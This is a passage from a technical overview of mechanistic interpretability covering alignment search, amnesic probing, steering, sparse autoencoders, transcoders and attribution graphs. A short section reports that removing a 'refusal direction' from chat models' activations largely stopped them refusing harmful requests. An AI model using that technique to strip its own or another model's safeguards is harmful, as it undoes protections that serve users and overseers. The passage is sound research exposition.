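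**Swapping a learned subspace.** Patching replaces everything a component holds. To swap only what lies along a direction v of length 1, researchers can use

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

where A is the input that supplies the new value and B is the one the model is working on. *Distributed alignment search* looks for suitable directions automatically. Atticus Geiger and others introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

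The search starts from an algorithm that the network might be following. For two-digit addition, the algorithm might add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and carry a one if the ones digits come to more than 9. The sum 27 + 64 has a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but insert the carry from 18 + 11, it answers 81 instead of 91. The search looks for k dimensions of the activation that have the same effect on the network when swapped. It learns an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the activations, and computes

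h′ = Rᵀ [first k coordinates of Rh_A, remaining coordinates of Rh_B]

As *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) puts it, this is patching in a transformed set of coordinates. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts R to minimise

−Σ log p(y* | B, h′)

where y* is the algorithm's answer after its own swap. The score on new pairs of inputs, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the share on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

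If every variable in the algorithm corresponds to a part of the network in this way, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose causal abstraction as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

| Intervention | What a change in the expected direction shows | What the lack of a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction | The output depended on something along it, possibly an overlapping concept | The network does not use the concept, has another copy, or compensates |
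| Adding a direction | Pushing along it can control the output | The direction, layer or strength is wrong |
| Patching a component | The component carries a difference between the two inputs that affects the output | The component does not settle the answer by itself |
| Swapping a learned subspace | The subspace can play the part of the algorithm's variable | The algorithm is wrong, the search failed, or the representation is not linear |

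### Removing a concept in numbers

The result of a removal depends on which vector one deletes. Take the earlier text with cats at strength 1 and happiness at strength 2, whose activation is (2.2, 1.6). The representation vector for cats is (1, 0) and the exact probe vector is (1, −0.75), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. The activation's reading along this direction is 0.8 × 2.2 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.8, so deleting the probe vector gives

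(2.2, 1.6) − 0.8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (1.56, 2.08)

| Change | Activation | Cat reading | Happiness reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 |
| Delete the probe vector | (1.56, 2.08) | 0 | 2.6 |
| Delete the representation vector | (0, 1.6) | −1.2 | 2 |
| Subtract the cat reading times the representation vector | (1.2, 1.6) | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the probe vector sets the cat reading to zero, but part of the cat signal now shows up as extra happiness. For cats at strength c and happiness at strength s, the activation becomes (s + 0.6c) × (0.6, 0.8). This still depends on c, so a new probe could find some information about cats.

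Deleting the representation vector leaves (0, 0.8s), which does not depend on c. The happiness reading stays correct, but any later component that reads cats with the exact probe vector gets −0.6s, a value that normal texts never produce. Only the last method gives the activation the same text would have without cats, and it requires knowing both vectors.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested which grammatical information BERT, an early language model from Google, uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, removed the probe's directions from the last layer's activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until no probe did better than guessing the most common label, then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of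 random directions.

Probes predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy and whether it ended one with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% or 94.3% afterwards. Removing broad parts of speech, which a probe predicted with 92% accuracy, reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while the random control reduced it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much removing the property reduced BERT's accuracy, although six is a small sample.

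BERT may still use phrases despite this result, because earlier layers may already have done so. In these tests BERT could also see the word it had to predict, which explains the high accuracy. With the word hidden, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points. Both drops were slightly larger than those from the random controls.

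The large drops for other properties are harder to interpret, because the method deleted so much. To remove grammatical relations, such as subject and object, it deleted the directions of 738 probe vectors from activations with only 768 dimensions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the study and compared the original method with a gentler one. For each label, the gentler method deletes a single direction, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the others. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

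| Property removed | Successive probe vectors | Same number of random directions | Differences of averages | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the first two rows, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting probe vectors, so the original method provides no evidence about grammar there. The gentler method lowered accuracy by 7 to 29 points, while its random controls had almost no effect. BERT seems to use grammatical information to predict words, but much less than the first study suggested.

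The cat example suggests why the gentler method needs to delete fewer directions. With balanced examples, the difference between the averages is the representation vector, so deleting it removes the concept in one step. Deleting a probe vector can leave traces of the concept that the next probe can still read.

### Refusal and steering

In 2024, Arditi's team described a refusal direction in 13 open chat models. They computed it for each model by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing this direction at every layer largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

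These results show that refusal depended on something along the direction and that pushing along it was enough to cause refusal. They don't rule out other directions, and later research has found several that also control refusal. The findings are compatible because a model could refuse whenever the sum of several signals passes a threshold. Removing one signal could then bring the sum below the threshold, and adding enough of any one could bring it above.

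Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tried to predict how well steering would work. They used six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personas, truthfulness and safety. For each set, the steering vector μ was the average activation for the desired answers minus the average for the undesired ones. They defined *steerability* as the rate at which the log-odds of the desired answer rose with steering strength.

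The best predictor was the ratio

|μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

where V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two groups of activations, summed over all neurons. The ratio is high when the groups are far apart relative to their spread. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.74 after controlling for differences between sets of questions. A longer vector might simply push harder at any given strength, but that can't explain the whole result. The average cosine between μ and the differences within individual pairs of answers, which ignores length, predicted steerability almost as well.

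To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in superposition, where they knew the true direction. The ratio correlated strongly with how closely μ matched that direction (0.91), weakly with the number of other active concepts (−0.33), and not at all with the largest overlap between directions. This suggests that steering often fails because the average difference points the wrong way, rather than because of superposition itself. But the evidence from real models is correlational, and the tests did not check whether steered models still wrote fluently.

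### Side effects and backups

Because directions overlap, an intervention on one concept can change others. In the cat example, deleting the probe vector raised happiness from 2 to 2.6, and a later layer might respond to that increase instead of to the removal of the cat concept. A successful swap can also change more than the intended concept. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for two relations, whether two things are equal and whether one word entails another. The subspace for entailment broke down into smaller parts that identified the individual words, while the subspace for equality did not.

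To test whether the removal had also damaged other information, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its final step. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that other information had been lost too. Even a full recovery doesn't prove that nothing else was lost, because the retrained step may use the labels to compensate for other missing information.

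Removing a component can also understate its effect, because later components may compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tom McGrath and others, in which later components that are normally inactive took over after the researchers disabled an earlier one. Suppose a component adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer, and a backup adds 2 whenever the component is missing. Removing the component then lowers the log-odds by only 1. Researchers can prevent this by holding the later components at their original activations during the test.

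### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can succeed along a direction the network does not use. Their smallest example takes a number x, computes the hidden activations (x, 0, x), and adds twice the second activation to the third, so the output is x. Only the third neuron carries x to the output. The first is *disconnected*, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, since it could affect the output but is always zero.

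Now swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the first two neurons. With x = 1 the activation is (1, 0, 1), and with x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Moving the second input's reading into the first gives

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had replaced the signal itself. The disconnected neuron supplied the difference between the inputs, and the swap passed it to the dormant neuron.

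Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small using sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before the name of the person to whom John gives something. The model completes them with "Mary". Distributed alignment search found a direction in the hidden layer of one MLP block that seemed to encode which name came first. Swapping activations along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47% on average, but replacing the block's *entire* hidden activation slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 14%.

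By contrast, swapping along a direction in the residual stream reversed the preference on average, even without the part of the direction that the next weights ignore. Earlier research on the same task had also found that attention heads write information about the names' positions to the stream just before this point.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test can reject genuine representations. In the small network, the third neuron carries the signal, but part of its direction, (0, −0.4, 0.8), also has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along what remains changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

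The calculation leaves the remainder at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5. But the same procedure also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that their labels for the three neurons are somewhat arbitrary, because a rotation of the hidden layer could make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that the same reasoning doesn't apply to the GPT-2 result, because such a rotation would have to mix different components there.

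Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search found anything in GPT-2's MLP block, since the swap changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in log-odds more informative, because several components usually share a task and three shifts of that size would change the answer. The failed swap of the whole activation seems to me the decisive comparison in principle. A simple precaution is to swap the whole component as well as the direction, and to be suspicious if only the direction works.

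### Matching any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search normally uses a rotation to map activations to the algorithm's variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a restriction on the map, almost any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of almost any network that solves it.

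The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table. It identifies the inputs from their activations, looks up the algorithm's answer after the swap, and picks an activation that makes the network output that answer. Because the map itself supplies the algorithm's answers, the match gives almost no information about the network.

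Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. They compared Pythia language models, on the task of completing sentences with the right name, to an algorithm that checks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched the models almost perfectly before the models were trained. It also matched models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task, though less well after training than before.

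Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's and came close to perfect only at the end of training. A rotation can't look up answers or compare two names, so a successful swap depends more on the network's computation. Linear probes are preferable to complex ones for the same reason.

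But the method then assumes linearity, so a successful search can't by itself confirm it. Some networks also store information in ways that no linear map can separate, such as the onion-like memories. Researchers will miss such representations if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they can find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma* and offer no general rule for how complex a map may be.

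### Can generalisation settle it?

One answer is to require the map to work on new kinds of input. A map of the network's own representation should still work on new names, which a lookup table would have no entries for. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map did poorly.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) develops this answer. It accepts the theorem and compares it to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. It proposes that a network may *implement* an algorithm in this minimal sense even if the algorithm is not a good *explanation* of what the network does. A good explanation should predict behaviour in new situations. The paper cites experiments in which variables located with linear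 maps helped predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency. It argues that this partially justifies linear maps, but that some networks will probably require more complex ones.

The reply gives researchers a reason to prefer one map over another, though the result depends on how different the new inputs are. The non-linear maps did generalise to new examples of the same kind. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests also restricting the candidate variables to those drawn from established linguistic rules.

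Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a map to make a subject's gender control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. The map succeeded in Pythia-1b by connecting a direction that distinguished masculine from feminine subjects to one that changed the verb. This resembles the dormant pathway, except that the network may use both directions for other purposes. The map was a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone.

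The same kind of map found a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping it changed answers by ten, as in the example of 91 and 81, and a model could plausibly compute a carry. To test whether the model uses this variable, Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The two directions could line up in a case where the model does use the variable, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects. They then deleted the whole plane, and accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. A backup mechanism could have hidden a larger effect, but together the two tests are strong evidence that the model does not normally use this variable to add.

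## Finding directions without labels and tracing mechanisms

Every probe so far started from a concept that a researcher had thought of, such as gender, deception or the carry in an addition. To find concepts that nobody has thought of, researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions from activations without labels. Researchers then work out what each direction means, usually by showing a language model the texts that activate it most strongly and asking for a description.

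### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation h, turns it into a longer list of numbers z, and tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are lists of constants, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Researchers call each entry of z a *latent* or a feature. "Latent" is the safer word, because an entry may not match anything the network uses. The standard loss, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, is the average over many activations of

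|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the balance. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making z smaller and D larger. A popular variant called TopK has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents.

The encoder is a set of linear probes with cut-offs. Row j of E acts as a probe vector. The constant bⱼ is often negative, in which case the ReLU sets latent j to zero unless the probe's reading is high enough. Column j of D is an estimate of a representation vector.

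The penalty makes the directions meaningful. In the two-neuron network with cats and happiness, an autoencoder with four latents could copy the positive and negative parts of each neuron. It would rebuild every activation perfectly without learning anything about either concept. But happiness at strength 1 produces (0.6, 0.8), so the penalty would be 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, compared with 1 for a latent that points along (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is therefore lowest when the latents point along the representation vectors. This argument holds only if activations are sums of fixed vectors and few concepts are active at once.

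The cut-off helps when there are more concepts than dimensions because it sets small amounts of interference to zero, as in the toy model of superposition. But it also hides weak concepts and can fail when several concepts are active at once.

Vompa points out that a standard encoder has the same limits as any other linear readout. A transformer could in principle use several layers to decode concepts packed too tightly for a sparse autoencoder to read. Vompa proposes an encoder that checks its first estimate against the activation and corrects it repeatedly.

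### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

The method builds on sparse coding from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1996 work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. In 2023, teams led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham applied sparse autoencoders to small transformers and found latents for DNA sequences, legal language and many other recognisable concepts.

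The next year, researchers scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One of the directions they found in Claude was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Some of these autoencoders have a million latents.

Many researchers hoped to go beyond finding some interesting directions and "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", an ambition quoted in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). A complete list might let someone verify that the model will never lie. That would require an autoencoder's latents to match the model's own features, but there is no known list of those features to check them against. Researchers had mostly relied on indirect measures, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds activations and how well a language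 model can describe its latents.

### Comparisons with ordinary probes

One way to test latents without a known list of the model's concepts is to use them in a practical task. If they match the model's concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should be less easily misled by accidental patterns than a probe on the raw activation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared the results with those of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the raw activation.

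Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task using validation data, once with the autoencoder probes available and once without, and compared the test scores. Choosing by test score would have favoured the larger set of methods. The autoencoder probes scored best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average test score. They also gave no overall advantage when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

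They also did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent detected it almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 when the texts were translated into French, where it did not respond to the phrase at all.

In 2024, an Anthropic team reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced this result. On 60 tasks, these probes beat ordinary probes that used only the last token 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through an attention-like weighted average.

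Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999. The best single latent did worse. Probes on several latents came close on familiar data, but their performance dropped more on the new data, the opposite of what the team had expected. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

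Sam Marks, a researcher who had used sparse autoencoders to edit classifiers, replied that this was not a fair test of sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a probe generalise better, because the best classifier may need many of them. The DeepMind team had also become less sure of their original reasoning, and Kantamneni and colleagues make the same concession. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but such a clear gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concept. The existing data can't settle this, because the model may represent "harmful intent" as a blend of concepts rather than a single one.

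Marks thought the better use was to remove a known bias when nobody has the labelled data to isolate it. His example was a classifier that relied on gender when reading short biographies, which his team had fixed by switching off latents that looked related to gender. He acknowledged that someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well.

Sparse autoencoders did help both groups find faults in their data. At DeepMind, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to discover that ChatGPT's text in one dataset was more likely than human text to end in a full stop. They could also find such faults by looking at the inputs that most activated an ordinary probe, but the latents already had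 descriptions.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a latent with a convincing description can be unreliable. A small autoencoder may have one latent for mathematics where a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry, which researchers call *feature splitting*. This does little harm as long as someone can find all the separate latents.

A worse problem is *feature absorption*, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described in *A is for Absorption*. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" responded to most words beginning with S, but not to "short". A separate latent for "short" was active instead, and its direction included a small component of "starts with S". The "short" latent's cosine with a probe for the letter was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar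 amount. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" latent, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular representation vectors, s and w, both of length 1. With one latent for each concept, the word "short" adds 2 units of penalty. A single latent that points along s + w has a column of length 1 in D, so it can produce the same activation by being active at √2, which adds only about 1.41 units. The autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by using this latent on "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" latent inactive.

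Chanin and colleagues confirmed the explanation with an artificial example of four concepts. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. An ordinary probe for the first letter always did better than the best latent.

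Absorption matters most for the intended safety uses. A latent for deception might work on nearly every example but stay inactive on one particular kind, and someone who looked only at the examples that activate it most strongly would miss this. A newer design called the Matryoshka autoencoder makes absorption less common, and the DeepMind team called it one of the more hopeful signs.

### Do two training runs find the same directions?

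Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn largely different latents, though they should find the same ones if they discover the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if a single latent in the other autoencoder matched both its probe vector and its representation vector, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both. Only 30% of latents were shared between autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents. A smaller pair trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

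Some of the unshared latents had good descriptions, so each run lacked concepts that appeared in another. Older autoencoders that use the penalty in the loss shared more of their latents across runs than TopK autoencoders did. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up activations but not a list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none, and the average rate was about 75%. Removing the stable latents damaged the rebuilt activations and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

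The unstable latents also occupied similar regions of activation space from run to run. This could happen because different sets of directions can cover the same plane, such as the one containing a circle of weekdays, and each run may find a different set. However, the regions in GPT-2 had an effective size of roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and regions that large overlap a good deal by chance. The similarity is therefore weaker support for this explanation than it would be for a small plane. The finding that stable latents matter more doesn't depend on this similarity.

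### Random networks and random directions

The most awkward results came from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. They had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted where the latent would be active. In many settings, random and trained models had similar scores, especially the larger models.

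A random network still receives real text and preserves some of the text's structure. A latent that responds only to the word "lion" is easy to describe whether or not the network has learned anything about lions. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. Latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers of trained models but not of random ones, as one would expect if the later layers of trained models contain more abstract concepts.

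The blogger agarriga argues in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that the experiment mainly shows how poor the automatic descriptions are, and expects them to improve as language models do. This reading is reasonable, but it also means that a good description was weaker evidence than people had thought.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the columns of D at random values. In another they let each column move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point, and in a third they froze E. These versions came close to ordinary autoencoders on all four standard measures:

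| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activation | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with a cosine limit is less random than it sounds, because training can still move its columns a long way. A column can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. But the comparison does show that the usual scores barely change when the directions are kept far from where training would have taken them.

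The same researchers also built artificial activations whose true directions they knew, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all belonging to the most frequent concepts. The test was hard because 20 active concepts in 100 dimensions cause a typical interference of √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.07 in the earlier example of a layer with 4,096 dimensions. Even so, TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common.

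By 2025 even some of the method's defenders had given up on a complete list. In the discussion of DeepMind's results, one participant compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which can suggest useful groupings without proving they are the true ones, and Marks agreed that he had always treated them that way. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said his team at DeepMind now preferred working on problems with a measurable result to pursuing a complete understanding of a model.

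### Transcoders: from storage to computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains at one point in the network, but not how the network computes the next activation from it. A *transcoder* is a variation that describes this step. It also has an encoder and a decoder, but it takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output. It can then replace the block, using a few active units in place of thousands of neurons.

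Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which each unit can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. If xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, the units in that layer have the activations

aˡ = JumpReLU(Eˡ xˡ)

where JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. The prediction for the MLP output at layer l adds up contributions from that layer and all earlier ones:

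ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ a¹ + D²→ˡ a² + … + Dˡ→ˡ aˡ

Training minimises the squared error of these predictions, summed over the layers, plus the penalty

λ Σ tanh(C |dᵢ| aᵢ)

where the sum covers every unit, dᵢ contains everything that unit i writes, and C is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active unit costs little more than a moderately active one. Letting one unit write to many layers keeps the description short. Otherwise a concept that persists through ten layers might need ten units in a row, each doing little more than passing it on.

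The Anthropic team trained transcoders with up to 10 million units on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the small model's MLP blocks with transcoders, its most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

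### Building an attribution graph

A match on half the prompts isn't good enough to explain any particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected copy of the model for each prompt they study. It takes five steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the numbers that layer normalisation divides by.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder, and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong as fixed error terms. The copy now gives exactly the original output.
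3. Hold the attention patterns and the normalisation constant. Every direct effect of one unit on another is now linear.
4. Calculate the strength of each effect and draw it as an arrow. The result is an *attribution graph*.
5. Remove the units and arrows that matter least to the answer, then group and label the rest.

The strength of the arrow from unit s to unit t is

Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ wₛ→ₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and the weight wₛ→ₜ measures how well what s writes matches what t reads, after attention has moved it between tokens. Suppose that s writes (0.6, 0.8) to the residual stream for each unit of its activation, and that t reads the stream directly with the vector (1, 0.5). The weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If s has an activation of 2, it adds 2 to the input of t. If a second unit adds −1.5 and nothing else contributes, t receives 0.5 in total, and it becomes active if its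 threshold is lower than that. All the arrows into a unit add up to its input in this way.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. With the team's usual settings, pruning leaves about a tenth of the units, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour.

**An acronym.** The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised its acronym. The attribution graph has three main paths:

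- Units active on "Digital" feed others that favour tokens with D in the first place.
- Units active on "Analytics" feed others that favour A in the second place.
- Units active on "Group" feed others that favour G in the third place.

All three paths lead to units that raise the score of the whole token "DAG", and each path also affects that score directly. Other units, active when the text is in the middle of an acronym or follows an N at the start of one, also raise the score.

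The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although the model has to detect that the N is already there. The team suspect that the word affects which tokens the attention heads attend to. A graph with fixed attention patterns can't show that, since it includes the information a head moves but not why the head moves it.

The exact match between the copy's output and the original's is not evidence for the graph either, because the error terms guarantee it. The copy could compute the same answer through a different mechanism. To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues pushed the original model's activations along a unit's direction and checked whether other units and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

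### Induction heads: a circuit in the attention patterns

A graph with fixed attention leaves out how the model computes where to attend, and induction heads, which continue repeated text, depend on that computation. Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction circuit in 2021, in small transformers without MLPs. It needs two heads in different layers because the second uses the first head's output.

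Suppose the model reads "Dr Vance smiled. Dr" and should predict "Vance" next, where each word and the full stop is one token. In the earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every token to the one before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the stream at the current position. The stream at "Vance" then contains two separate pieces of information, "this token is Vance" and "the previous token was Dr".

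The later head is the induction head. At the final "Dr", it forms its query from the current token, in effect a search for places where the previous token was "Dr". Its keys read what the earlier head wrote:

| Token | What the previous-token head wrote there | Match with the query | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr | Nothing useful | 0 | 1.7% |
| Vance | Previous token: Dr | 4 | 93.2% |
| smiled | Previous token: Vance | 0 | 1.7% |
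| . | Previous token: smiled | 0 | 1.7% |
| Dr | Previous token: full stop | 0 | 1.7% |

The scores of 4 and 0 are made up for the example, and softmax turns them into the percentages. The induction head therefore takes most of its information from "Vance". It copies "this token is Vance", which the match did not use, to the final "Dr" in a form that raises the score of "Vance" as the next token.

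This account makes predictions we can test. If we switch off the previous-token head, all five scores should become 0, attention should spread evenly at 20% each, and the model should lose its support for predicting "Vance". If we move "previous token: Dr" from "Vance" to "smiled", the model should predict "smiled". A probe could find both the previous token and the current token at "Vance" without showing that the network uses the previous token to choose where to attend and the current token as the answer.

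An attribution graph of this prompt would contain an arrow from the first "Vance" to the predicted "Vance". It would leave out the previous-token head's contribution, which is only to change where the later head attends.

In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found heads that behave the same way in larger transformers. Their evidence was causal for small models without MLPs but mostly correlational for large ones, where other components may also contribute.

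### Turning activations into words

Some newer methods translate an activation into words instead of producing a long list of unlabelled directions. The simplest method of this kind, the *logit lens*, is older. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the activation came from the last layer. This works fairly well near the end of a network but badly in earlier layers, where the same direction can mean something else.

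In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to correct for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change to one vector changes another. For each layer l, they calculated how a change to the activation at one token affects the last layer at that token and every later one, and averaged over a thousand texts:

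Jₗ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₗ

They then read an activation with

softmax(U · norm(Jₗ hₗ))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Each row of U Jₗ is the vector for one token, so the lens amounts to tens of thousands of linear probes that come with labels. Their weights come from the model's own computation instead of labelled examples. Averaging over texts picks out what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, rather than its effect in one context.

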